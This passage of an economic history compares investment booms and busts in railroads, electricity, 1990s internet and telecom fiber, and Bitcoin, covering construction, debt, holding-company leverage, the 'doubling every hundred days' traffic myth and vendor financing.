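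Revenue did worse than traffic. Railroad earnings were 4 percent lower in 1874 than in 1873, and 8 percent lower in the first seven months of 1875 than in the same months of 1873, according to FRED's monthly series *Railroad Gross Earnings for United States*. A price war explains much of the gap. Daggett describes five independent lines competing for traffic between Chicago and the East Coast. The price of sending 100 pounds of grain from Chicago to New York fell from 60 cents in December 1873 to 30 cents in March 1875, and to 20 cents in May 1876. The passenger fare on the same route fell from $22 to $15.

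A 4 to 8 percent fall in revenue would be an ordinary bad year for a company without debt, but it was much more dangerous for railroads that had borrowed at fixed interest to pay for most of their construction and had counted on rapid growth to cover that interest.

### Was the fall faster than in Britain?

After its peak, railway construction fell at about the same speed in Britain and the United States. British railway spending dropped 70 percent between 1847 and 1850, by Odlyzko's figures. The miles added each year in the United States dropped 71 percent between 1871 and 1874, or 81 percent between 1872 and 1875 by the *Railroad Gazette* count.

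Construction fell much sooner in the American bust than in the British one. British spending kept rising for two years after share prices began to fall, and Odlyzko notes that in 1847 railway laborers outnumbered the British Army about two to one. In the United States, construction was already falling when the panic came, and within about three months of it companies were laying track at little more than a third of the previous year's rate. This is to be expected from the way American railroads were funded, since investors had no obligation to buy new bonds from companies such as the Northern Pacific.

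The comparison is rough because the British figures are in pounds and the American ones are in miles. Companies spend money on a line before it opens, so American spending may have started falling even earlier than mileage did.

Construction also recovered sooner in the United States. American construction reached its low three or four years after its peak, while British spending reached its low in 1856, nine years after its peak. One likely reason is that the United States still had far more empty land to cross.

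### The second boom and the receiverships of 1893

Investors later returned, and companies added 11,569 miles of railroad in 1882. Additions fell to 2,975 miles in 1885, then rose to 12,876 in 1887, the highest figure in a series that runs to 1911. Companies added only 2,346 miles in 1893, so that year can't have been a peak in construction, although Ahamed dates the two later booms to 1881 and 1893. Additions kept falling until 1896, when they reached 1,654 miles.

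Freight on all American railroads more than doubled between 1882 and 1892, yet the industry had another debt crisis. In 1893 alone, courts took over railroads with more than 27,000 miles of line and almost $2 billion in shares and bonds, according to Daggett. In December, Bradstreet's, a business weekly, estimated that insolvent railroads had 24 percent of the country's mileage and 20 percent of its railroad bonds. Giesecke and colleagues found that more than a quarter of all corporate bonds defaulted between 1891 and 1896, the second-worst episode in their data. The Northern Pacific, which had finally opened in 1883, was among the railroads that failed.

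This time freight traffic did fall, by 14 percent in 1894, but it passed its 1893 level in 1896 and was 51 percent above that level by 1900, according to NBER's *Railroad Revenue Freight Ton-Miles for United States*.

Growing traffic did not protect the lenders in either crisis. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that railroads struggled to repay their debts because most of the benefit went to the rest of the economy, not to their owners. In the price wars of the 1870s, for example, shippers and passengers got the savings. Competition later weakened as financiers merged the bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s seven groups controlled two-thirds of the mileage.

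Most of the failed companies had settled with their lenders by 1899. Railroad revenue rose from $1.3 billion that year to $2.3 billion in 1906. Yards and terminals became so crowded that one prominent railroad officer wanted the industry to spend more than $5 billion to catch up with its traffic.

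## Electricity, 1882 to 1932

Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. By 1930 electricity drove most American factories and lit about two-thirds of American homes. This spread took half a century, but investors' enthusiasm came in shorter bursts. The first lasted a few months in 1882, when electricity could do little except light streets and rich people's houses.

### The Brush boom

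The arc lamp, in which current jumps between two carbon rods, was the first electric light to sell widely. It was too harsh and noisy for a living room but suited streets, railway stations and foundries. Charles Brush, an inventor in Cleveland, Ohio, lit the city's main square with twelve arc lamps in April 1879. Investors in Cleveland and London then backed the same system, with very different results. Goldfarb and Kirsch use this contrast to introduce their wider study of technology bubbles.

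Cleveland had no share boom. Brush's company had $3 million of capital, mostly from wealthy local businessmen who knew him or his backers. They seem to have wanted dividends, and they would have struggled to resell their shares anyway, because the city had no stock exchange until 1900. Perhaps forty dubious lighting ventures tried to raise money there, apparently without much success.

In London, the Anglo-American Brush company bought the rights to the system outside North America in 1880 and sold regional licenses to other new companies. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorized capital, the most they could raise by issuing shares. The New Zealand Herald's *Electric Lighting*, a letter from its London correspondent, described investors rushing into any scheme that could show a spark. It reported that Anglo-American shares on which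 holders had paid £4 had sold for £39.

Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference largely to the stock markets. The London exchange listed small companies, and its traders settled only every two weeks, so they could buy shares they couldn't afford and sell them before payment was due. New York traders had to settle the next day, and the exchange there limited which companies it listed. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two cities that differed in many other ways, including size. Goldfarb and Kirsch themselves warn against generalizing from one example.

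Prices first fell in mid-May, when Anglo-American lost £600,000 of market value in three days. Its shares still traded above face value, and shares in its most important licensee, the Hammond company, didn't peak until June. In *The False Start*, Kennedy and Delargy (2025) blame Anglo-American's directors for much of what followed. In August the directors paid out the license fees as a special dividend and gave themselves a bonus. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay bank loans they had never disclosed. The directors and their allies owed nothing because their own shares were fully paid.

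The partly paid shares fell to a low of £1 in early 1884, when holders had paid in £8 a share. If the newspaper's £39 is right, the price had fallen 97 percent in less than two years. Money from calls on partly paid shares had kept railway construction going for years after a crash, but here it went to pay off a bank.

The table shows how much British electrical companies raised each year, according to Kennedy and Delargy.

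| Year | Money raised (£ thousand) |
|---|---|
| 1880 | 518 |
| 1881 | 150 |
| 1882 | 2,157 |
| 1883 | 171 |
| 1884 | 192 |
| 1885 | 152 |
| 1886 | 91 |
| 1887 | 635 |
| 1888 | 745 |

In 1882, electricity companies raised far less than the £9 million of capital they had registered, and only about a twentieth of what British railways spent in 1847. This was still a lot for such a young industry. By comparison, Edison had raised only about £370,000 by 1886.

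### Did the bust delay British lighting?

London lagged behind Paris and New York in electric lighting well into the 1890s. Historians have blamed both the bust and the Electric Lighting Act of August 1882. The act let a local authority buy out a private power company after 21 years for the second-hand value of its equipment, with no payment for the company's profits. In August 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years and made the terms more generous to the companies.

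The act is unlikely to have caused the crash, since share prices began to fall three months before it passed. Kennedy and Delargy's *Shorting the Future?* (2020) found that neither regulation nor competition from gas lighting had a perceptible effect on the shares' performance in 1882. The act could still have discouraged companies from building power stations over the next six years.

The timing of the recovery suggests that it did. Nobody was supplying electricity under the act in 1884. Investors returned in 1887, when they expected Parliament to change the law, and £561,000 of the £635,000 raised that year went to new companies that sold power.

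Kennedy and Delargy reply that bold entrepreneurs could get around the act. A Liverpool company, for example, ran its cables over roofs to avoid the public streets, and its shareholders earned 9.3 percent a year until the city bought them out in 1896. The 17 companies that local authorities bought before 1914 earned an average of 11.1 percent, so the fear of being bought out looks mistaken. However, at least 12 of them began after the 1888 amendment, so their returns are weak evidence about the risks under the original law. The four that certainly began earlier earned between 2.7 and 12.4 percent.

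The bust probably did more harm to the companies that made electrical equipment. Robert Hammond, arguably the country's most competent electrical engineer, couldn't find new investors after 1882 and closed his company in 1885. Customers had become wary and demanded long warranties, while failed licensees sold off their equipment cheaply. A weak economy can't explain much of this, because GDP fell only about 3.5 percent between 1882 and 1885.

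Companies had problems besides a lack of money. Woodhouse and Rawson, the largest of the new equipment makers, had raised more than £500,000 in cash by 1892, but it lost heavily on badly managed contracts and a failed lighting scheme in Paris. Its shareholders had it wound up in 1893.

Most likely, the law held back power companies for about five years and the bust left Britain with a weak equipment industry for much longer. When construction began in earnest, British power companies had to rely heavily on foreign suppliers. The railway manias had left behind usable track, but investors in the 1882 boom got very little for their money, partly because so much of it went on licenses and dividends.

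### The panic of 1893 and the slow spread of electricity

American electrical companies had their own crisis in the financial panic of 1893. General Electric, formed by a merger the year before, had accepted shares and bonds from local power companies as payment for equipment. The panic made these hard to sell just when General Electric needed cash to repay its debts. It sold a large block of them for roughly a third of face value, and its own shares lost about three-quarters of their value that year. The company survived but paid no dividend on its ordinary shares for several years.

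Electricity kept spreading after the panic, but much faster in some uses than in others. Street railways electrified fastest. Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, put the first fully successful electric street railway into service in Richmond, Virginia, in 1888, and by 1902 about 97 percent of American street-railway track was electric. According to census figures, 8 percent of American homes had electricity in 1907, 35 percent in 1920 and 68 percent in 1930. The share of farm homes with electricity was still about 10 percent in 1930.

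Factories were also slow to adopt electricity. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), electricity first drove factory machinery in about 1883. The next table combines Devine's figures with the 1919 electric share from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Both productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
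|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, while electricity's share of factory power doubled. Output per hour rose 72 percent in the following decade.

David and Wright find the same break in total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined). In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) gives lower estimates of productivity growth across the American economy from 1899 to 1941 than earlier work did, so the size of the jump is less certain than its timing.

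### Why factories had to be redesigned

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long steel shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts running from the shafts drove each machine. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, whether or not that suited the order of production. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop work in the whole building.

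At first, manufacturers mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. A single motor might drive more than a thousand looms. This could be convenient, especially if a distant river supplied cheap power, but it left the factory's layout unchanged. At least one shoe factory in Maine still worked this way in 1962.

The next arrangement was "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A department could now shut down its machines without stopping the others. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 percent of a factory's coal, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. Even the best case cut total costs by only about 0.75 percent, which gave owners little reason to scrap a working steam engine.

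The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, manufacturers could put machines in the order the work required and use cranes to move materials. They could also build lighter, single-story factories. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had risen 20 to 30 percent with the same machines and workers.

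Those manufacturers were enthusiasts, and they may have credited electricity with improvements that had other causes. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, has better evidence from cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. He compared how mills changed after switching to electricity with how mills that had not switched changed over the same period. Electricity raised output per worker by about 10 percent. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also more productive than those that kept some steam or water power. Redesign may explain this difference, but better-run mills may also have been more likely to switch completely.

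A gain of 10 percent is much smaller than the 72 percent rise in output per hour during the 1920s. Some of the rest probably came from new factories, which could use electricity better than old ones. Damron cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labor more carefully.

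The technical advantages of separate motors were known by about 1900, but much of the delay in adopting them was due to cost. Separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared one, because each had to handle its own machine's maximum load. Many older factories still worked well enough that replacing them would not have paid. Power from utilities became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914, and many places had no supply at all. In North Carolina, factories near a hydroelectric plant were more likely than remote ones to have electricity, but only if they were within 30 kilometers of it.

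The large productivity gains therefore arrived almost forty years after Edison's first power stations, and 25 years after 1894, the date used earlier for 1 percent adoption. Few investors can wait that long, and many of the companies that went public in 1882 closed within three years.

### How holding companies multiplied debt

By the 1920s, selling electricity was a profitable, growing business that needed a lot of capital. Holding companies, which own controlling stakes in other companies, bought local utilities and raised money for them. David and Wright give them some of the credit for the large regional networks that made power cheaper. But a holding company could also borrow to buy a utility's shares, and a second holding company could borrow to buy shares in the first.

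In this example, a utility has $100 million of power stations and lines, funded partly by borrowing $70 million at 5 percent. A lower holding company buys all $30 million of the utility's shares, borrowing $20 million at 6 percent to do so. An upper holding company buys all $10 million of the lower company's shares, borrowing $6 million at 6 percent. Each company passes all its profit up to its owner. The last three columns show profit after interest, in millions of dollars, if the utility earns $6 million, $5.4 million or $4.8 million before interest.

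| Company | Borrowed | Own shares | Yearly interest | Utility earns 6.0 | Utility earns 5.4 | Utility earns 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 70 | 30 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 1.90 | 1.30 |
| Lower holding company | 20 | 10 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Upper holding company | 6 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.26 |

In a good year the upper company's shareholders earn 23.5 percent on their $4 million, compared with 8.3 percent on the utility's shares. A 10 percent fall in the utility's earnings cuts the upper company's profit by 64 percent. After a 20 percent fall, the upper company can't pay its interest, although the utility still earns more than enough to pay its own. The three companies have borrowed $96 million against $100 million of equipment, and anyone with just over $2 million of the upper company's shares controls all the equipment.

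The real structures often had more layers and several kinds of shares. By the early 1930s, eight groups controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry in the United States.

### Radio, Insull and the crash

Radio gave households another reason to want electricity and investors another industry to invest in. In the early 1920s nobody knew who would make money from radio. Department stores ran stations to attract shoppers, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) broadcast programs to sell radio sets. Goldfarb and Kirsch suggest that this uncertainty may have increased demand for radio shares, because investors with different theories could each find a company to buy.

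RCA's shares rose about fivefold between March 1928 and September 1929, allowing for a share split, though it had never paid a dividend on them. By 1932 they had lost about 98 percent of their value. The Dow Jones index of utility shares fell from about 145 in September 1929 to about 17 in July 1932, a fall of 89 percent in 34 months. Industrial shares fell by about as much, so everyday demand for electricity gave investors in utilities little protection. The utility index did not return to its 1929 peak until the mid-1960s, even before adjusting for inflation.

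The most famous failure was the group run by Samuel Insull, once Edison's secretary. Insull took over a small Chicago power company in 1892 and expanded it by cutting prices and finding customers who needed power at different times of day. The business had real customers, but in 1928 and 1929 he added two investment companies on top of it, largely to protect his control. In 1930 the group paid about $56 million, mostly borrowed, for a rival investor's shares.

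The lenders held shares in Insull's companies as security. As share prices fell, the lenders demanded more shares, until the two investment companies had none left to pledge. Both went into receivership in April 1932, along with Middle West Utilities, the group's main holding company. The Chicago power company stayed solvent and kept supplying electricity. A jury acquitted Insull of fraud in 1934, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to break up most of the stacked holding companies.

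### Electricity use in the Depression

Americans used less electricity during the Depression, but usage fell far less than share prices. Federal statistics show that utilities generated 14 percent less in 1932 than in 1929 and had passed the 1929 level by 1935. Industrial production roughly halved over the same three years, so factories accounted for most of the decline. The average household customer used about 600 kilowatt-hours in 1932, up from about 500 in 1929, and the number of homes with a radio rose from about 10 million to 18 million.

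Construction fell much further than electricity use. Utilities' spending on new plant peaked in 1930, a year after their share prices, and fell by more than four-fifths by 1933. Utilities had little reason to build because their power stations already had spare capacity, and investors who had just lost money on holding companies were unlikely to lend them more.

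## The internet and telecoms boom, 1995 to 2002

The United States had two technology booms at once in the late 1990s. Investors bid up the shares of internet companies ("dot-coms"), which sold toys, groceries or advertising online and owned fairly little equipment. Meanwhile, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. Both booms turned to bust in 2000. Telecoms accounted for most of the construction and probably most of the damage to the wider economy, although people often treat the two booms as a single "dot-com bubble".

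The Nasdaq Composite in the table below is an index of the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, where most young technology companies were listed. The telecom dates are approximate because the spending figures are annual.

| Phase | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the Nasdaq | August 1995 | March 2000 | 55 |
| Rise of dot-com shares | End of 1997 | March 2000 | About 27 |
| Fall of the Nasdaq | March 2000 | October 2002 | 31 |
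| Nasdaq's climb back to its old peak | October 2002 | April 2015 | 150 |
| The same climb, after inflation | October 2002 | January 2018 | 183 |
| Rise of telecom spending | Early 1997 | Late 2000 | About 48 |
| Fall of telecom spending | Late 2000 | Late 2002 | About 24 |
| Recession | March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 |

### Internet shares

Netscape, which made the first widely used commercial web browser, went public on August 9, 1995. The Nasdaq closed that day at 1,005. It reached 5,132 on March 10, 2000, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch, and closed that day at 5,048. About half the rise came in the last four months. Fox Business' *Milestones for the Nasdaq composite* shows that the index first closed above 3,000 in November 1999 and above 5,000 the day before the peak.

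Netscape's flotation, though a convenient starting point, doesn't fit the rule of starting from the low before prices first double within two years. The Nasdaq took more than four years to go from 1,000 to 3,000. Dot-com shares, which were at the center of the boom, rose much faster. An index of 400 of them increased tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80 percent in nine months. The boom lasted a little over two years when measured by these shares, about half as long as when measured by the Nasdaq.

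Investors had no reliable way to value these companies. In February 2000 they valued each Yahoo customer at three times as much as each Amazon customer, because they expected online advertising to be more profitable than online shops. Venture capitalists (investors in young private companies) with less than five years' experience increased their share of venture investments from 10 percent in the early 1990s to 40 percent in 2000. Customers of E*Trade, a cheap online broker, were more than seven times as likely to trade with borrowed money as customers of the traditional broker Merrill Lynch.

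The Nasdaq closed at its low of 1,114 on October 9, 2002, 78 percent below its closing peak. It passed that peak on April 23, 2015, a little over 15 years after setting it. Adjusted for inflation, it was still 27 percent below the old record, which Fox Business' *By the numbers* (2015) put at 6,908 in 2015 dollars. Goldfarb and Kirsch date the recovery after inflation to January 2018, almost 18 years after the peak. Counting dividends would make both recovery dates somewhat earlier.

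Even these dates make the recovery look better than it was for people who invested in 2000. The Nasdaq had 1,207 technology companies in 2000 and only 443 in 2015, so much of the recovery came from companies that an investor at the peak might not have owned. Shares in eToys, the online toy shop, fell from $86 in February 2000 to $6.25 in November and then to nine cents, and never recovered because the company closed.

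### The race to lay fiber

Dot-coms spent little on equipment compared with telecom companies. In *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, Doms estimated how much each contributed to the swings in business spending on computers, software and communications equipment. There were no good statistics on dot-coms, so Doms started from venture capital funding outside health care and biotechnology, which rose from nearly $18 billion in 1998 to nearly $98 billion in 2000. If dot-coms spent 5 percent of that money on information technology, they account for about 7.5 percent of the fall in information technology spending between 2000 and 2002. A second method, based on employment, gives 13 percent. Telecom companies account for more than two-thirds of the fall in 2001 and nearly all of it in 2002. These are rough estimates, but Doms found that telecom companies had an outsized role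 in 2000 and 2001 under a wide range of assumptions.

The construction boom resulted from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local telephone markets to new competitors, and from rapid improvements in fiber-optic equipment. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997. Capital spending by publicly traded American telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. The 2000 figure was about 1.2 percent of GDP, roughly a sixth of the share that Britain spent on railways in 1847.

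The fastest growth was in long-haul networks, which connect cities. The United States had 143,000 route miles of fiber in 1996 and 320,000 in 2000. The number of companies with nationwide networks grew from four in 1990 to ten by 2000. Long-haul companies built along the same routes, much as British railway promoters had built competing lines to the same towns. Chicago went from about five carriers in 1990 to about twenty a decade or so later.

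Doms gives several reasons why even sensible companies might build too much. A network that connects twenty cities is worth more than two that connect ten each, so companies wanted to build large ones. Each company also hoped to finish first and take the customers. And digging a trench costs far more than the fiber, so it's cheaper to lay many spare strands at once than to dig again later.

Engineers were also learning to send more data through each strand by using many colors of light at once, each as a separate channel. The first such systems had two channels per strand, and by 2003 a strand could have more than 100. A company could therefore multiply the capacity of an existing cable by changing the equipment at its ends, which made much of the new cable unnecessary.

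### "Doubling every hundred days"

The usual justification for spending on this scale was a forecast from WorldCom, a telephone company whose subsidiary UUNet ran the largest part of the internet's backbone, the long-distance links that carry traffic between smaller networks. From about 1996, UUNet and WorldCom executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days or every three months. Sidak's *The Failure of Good Intentions* lists Vice President Al Gore, two chairmen of the Federal Communications Commission and much of the press among those who repeated the claim. The Commerce Department printed it in a 1998 report.

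At that rate, traffic grows more than twelvefold in a year. A company that believed the claim in 1997 would have expected about 2,000 times as much traffic three years later, compared with eight times as much if traffic doubled once a year. With the higher forecast, almost any amount of new fiber looked too small. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the long-haul company Level 3, told financial analysts that the rapid doubling proved the supply of fiber could not possibly meet demand within the next few years.

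Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed that the claim had been true only briefly. Traffic on the American backbone roughly doubled each year in the early 1990s. It grew at something like the claimed rate in 1995 and 1996, as web browsers and flat monthly fees brought the general public online, and from early 1997 it went back to roughly doubling each year. "Roughly doubling" here means growth of 70 to 150 percent a year. Most carriers kept their figures secret, so part of the evidence is indirect, but even a higher estimate, from the consulting firm RHK, put growth at only about 200 percent a year.

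Simple arithmetic was enough to disprove the claim. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold. Shared among 500 million users, that would have been enough for each of them to watch fairly good video around the clock. Most users then had slow modems and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

The growth that WorldCom's executives described between 1997 and 2001 may have been real, but Odlyzko (2010) found that they were mostly talking about the capacity of UUNet's own network, not how much data people sent. WorldCom gave the same explanation in 2002, according to Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. But UUNet's chief operating officer told the *Washington Post* in September 2000 that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years. When listeners mistook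 growth in capacity for growth in demand, one company's construction gave its competitors a reason to build more.

Odlyzko later asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they had thought of the claim at the time. According to Odlyzko's summary of their replies, newcomers at small companies, whose own traffic was often growing explosively, tended to take it seriously. Veterans at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that it was false, but they didn't say so in public. Some didn't want to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders. The claim was also useful inside a company, because nobody examined an expansion plan very closely if the internet was growing so fast.

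The myth also changed how carriers interpreted their own figures. If traffic everywhere was growing tenfold a year, a carrier whose traffic had only doubled must be losing customers to rivals and needed to build faster. Managers of AT&T's internet service believed something like this at the end of 2000. Their traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so if the whole market was only doubling, their share was doubling. When Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T's research laboratory, explained this to them, many seemed disappointed. Another large carrier, Genuity, decided not to publicize its doubts because outsiders might conclude that it was losing market share.

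How much blame WorldCom deserves is debatable. Sidak thinks competitors reasonably believed the company, because it carried about 37 percent of internet traffic and had figures nobody else could see. Several telecom companies had hired Sidak to analyze WorldCom's fraud and bankruptcy, so his view calls for some caution. Competitors could at least have compared the claim with their own traffic, as the veteran engineers did. But the false figure probably made it easier to raise money, since investors had no traffic data of their own to check it against.

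### Suppliers that lent to their customers

Telecom equipment makers also lent money to their customers, a practice called vendor financing. General Electric had taken a similar risk in the 1890s by accepting power companies' shares and bonds as payment. Commentators now see a parallel in circular deals among AI companies.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a new telephone company $100 million of equipment and lends it the whole price. If the equipment cost $70 million to make, the manufacturer can report $100 million of sales and a $30 million profit, although it has received no cash. The loan also helps the customer grow, which may persuade others to invest in it. If the customer then goes bankrupt and its lenders recover ten cents on the dollar, the manufacturer gets back $10 million. It has lost $60 million of the $70 million it spent making the equipment, along with any future orders from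 that customer.

By the fall of 2000, Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. One customer was Winstar, a young company that connected office buildings to telephone and internet networks by rooftop radio. Lucent had agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more.

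Vendor financing probably kept equipment sales growing for a while after share prices had peaked, because new carriers could keep buying without selling shares. It also made sales a poor measure of demand, since a manufacturer could have many orders from carriers with few paying users. The manufacturers that lost orders in 2001 also held their customers' bad debts.

### The collapse in spending

Telecom companies' capital spending fell from $121 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002, a drop of 60 percent. New local telephone companies cut theirs by almost 80 percent, and spending on long-haul networks fell the most. Spending on mobile networks was the steadiest. Doms expected total spending to recover to a little over $55 billion in 2003, which would make 2002 the trough.

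The fall in 2001 is harder to measure. Company accounts show a drop of 25 percent that year, but the Census Bureau's survey shows only 7 percent. Doms suspected that the survey understated the fall, given how many companies were going bankrupt or announcing cuts. WorldCom's accounts were unreliable too. In June 2002 the company admitted that it had improperly accounted for $3.8 billion of expenses, mainly by recording running costs as capital spending, much as the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway had done in the 1860s. This inflated both WorldCom's profits and the industry's reported investment.

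Spending peaked some months after share prices, probably about nine, although annual figures are too coarse to confirm the exact lag. At the end of 2000, nine months after the Nasdaq's peak, American businesses were still spending 29 percent more on communications equipment than a year earlier. A year later, they were spending 21 percent less. The lag was shorter than the two years in the British railway boom of the 1840s. Telecom companies depended on new lending, as American railroads had in the 1870s, but many had raised large sums in advance and could keep building until that money ran out.

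Traffic kept growing throughout the bust, but prices fell faster. Dreazen reported that the price of network capacity had fallen by an average of 65 percent a year over the previous two years. If a carrier's traffic doubled in a year while its price fell by 65 percent, its revenue would fall by 30 percent. Like the American railroads of the 1870s, telecom companies owed fixed interest on their debts and were carrying more traffic for less money.

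Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. XO Communications, 360networks and many smaller carriers also failed. Level 3 survived, partly thanks to $500 million from a group that included the investor Warren Buffett, but its shares lost more than 95 percent of their value. Shares in Corning, the largest maker of optical fiber, fell from nearly $100 in 2000 to about $1 in 2002, according to Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech 'glut'?*. Worldwide, the telecom industry had built up more than $1 trillion of debt, and its shares lost $4 trillion in value. According to Noam (2006), the industry stabilized in 2004, with spending still well below that of the boom years.

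The cables stayed in service when their owners went bankrupt. Bankruptcy often left a carrier with little debt, so the carrier could charge less than competitors still paying interest.

### A mild recession

The American recession of March to November 2001 was one of the shortest since the Second World War. Unemployment rose from 4.3 to 5.5 percent over those eight months and continued rising to 6.3 percent in June 2003. *IT Investment* (Doms 2005) found that the sharp drop in technology spending helped cause the recession. Such spending had added about three-quarters of a percentage point to economic growth in each of the three previous years, but it subtracted 0.4 points in 2001.

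The damage may have stayed limited partly because shareholders and bondholders took most of the losses. The bust set off no bank runs like those of 1873. The Federal Reserve also cut its main interest rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent in 2001.

Outside telecoms and dot-coms, much of the technology spending of the 1990s seems to have been sensible. Doms compared it with the predictions of a Federal Reserve model in which companies buy more equipment as it gets cheaper. Computer prices were falling by about 21 percent a year in the late 1990s, and the model accounts for most of the growth in spending up to 1998. The model was less accurate after that, predicting growth of 14.7 percent in 1999, when spending rose 20.5 percent, and 7.9 percent in 2001, when spending fell 7.8 percent.

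Productivity also kept improving after the crash. Output per hour grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by 3.1 percent a year from 1995 to the end of 2003. Growth this fast would be surprising if companies had wasted most of what they spent on computers and software, although many other things affect productivity.

### How much fiber was unused?

The best-known figure for the fiber glut comes from the research firm TeleGeography, which estimated in 2002 that only 2.7 percent of installed US fiber was in use. Laser Focus World quotes another TeleGeography estimate, that 10 percent of fibers carried traffic and those fibers used only 10 percent of their channels. That is about 1 percent of what the cables could have carried with full equipment at each end.

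Some people in the industry thought the glut was exaggerated. According to *Is Fiber Glut Real?*, the consultancy TeleChoice and its client Williams Communications, a long-haul carrier, believed that only three American routes had too much capacity. They argued that fiber without equipment attached ("dark fiber") should not count, and that more than 63 percent of routes between major cities were at or near capacity. Williams had an obvious interest in this conclusion and went bankrupt in April 2002.

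A well-planned network will have a lot of dark, or unused, fiber, because adding spare strands costs little while a trench is open. Companies also keep spare capacity on the fiber they do use, because a nearly full network is slow. Odlyzko gives the example of the link between Swiss universities and the United States. Between May 1996 and February 2001 its traffic grew about twentyfold and its capacity about a hundredfold, although nobody was speculating on it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites research by Hogendorn suggesting that the headline figures overstate duplication, because several companies could count the same cable when they leased or swapped capacity.

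The 2.7 percent figure therefore overstates the waste. The fall in prices and the bankruptcies are better evidence that companies had built too much, because neither depends on how unused strands are counted.

### Who used the cheap fiber

Many of the eventual users had paid nothing toward building the networks. Google began buying dark fiber around 2005 to connect its data centers. Cheap long-distance capacity also helped make online video affordable, including YouTube, which started in 2005, and Netflix streaming, which started in 2007. Indian companies bought some of the undersea cables. Reliance agreed in 2003 to pay about $200 million for FLAG Telecom, which had recently been through bankruptcy. In 2005 VSNL, part of the Tata group, paid $130 million for Tyco's global cable network, which had cost more than $2 billion to build. Level 3 bought Global Crossing in 2011.

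It isn't clear how much of the spare fiber anyone ever used. A contributor to the network operators' mailing list had the impression that much of the fiber laid around 2000 never carried traffic, because better fiber was available by the time anyone needed it. In some cases, companies avoided digging another trench by running the newer fiber through empty pipes that builders had buried alongside the original cables.

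## Cryptocurrency cycles since 2011

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can send to one another without a bank, using a shared public ledger. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, is the oldest and largest. Unlike a railway share, which is a claim on the railway's profits, a bitcoin pays its owner nothing, so the owner can gain only by selling it for more than it cost. Bitcoin is therefore the closest of the six cases to speculation without revenue. It is also the only one that has gone through several complete booms and busts within fifteen years.

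### Four complete cycles and a fifth in progress

Most of the peaks and lows below come from *What Bitcoin Did Every Time It Fell 50% From Its All-Time High* (Daodu, 2026). *Bitcoin's 411-Day Decline Is Its Longest Ever* covers the 2021–2022 bust, and the latest low comes from *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Trough before the rise | Peak | Months of rise | Low after the peak | Drawdown | Months of fall | Months from peak to new high |
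|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010, under $0.10 (first exchange prices) | June 2011, $29.60 | 11 | November 2011, $2.05 | 93% | 5 | 20 |
| November 2011, $2.05 | November 2013, $1,156 | 24 | January 2015, $172 | 85% | 14 | 39 |
| January 2015, $172 | December 2017, $19,927 | 35 | December 2018, $3,189 | 84% | 12 | 36 |
| December 2018, $3,189 | November 2021, $68,770 | 35 | November 2022, $15,598 | 77% | 12 | 28 |
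| November 2022, $15,598 | October 2025, $126,296 | 35 | December 2026, $40,907 so far | 68% so far | 14 so far | None yet |

The number of cycles depends on the rule for counting them. Bitcoin also fell by more than half after April 2021, then set a new record that November. If every fall of at least 45 percent from a record counted as a bust, that fall would be a separate one, as would the fall in the spring of 2013. The table leaves both out because prices recovered within months.

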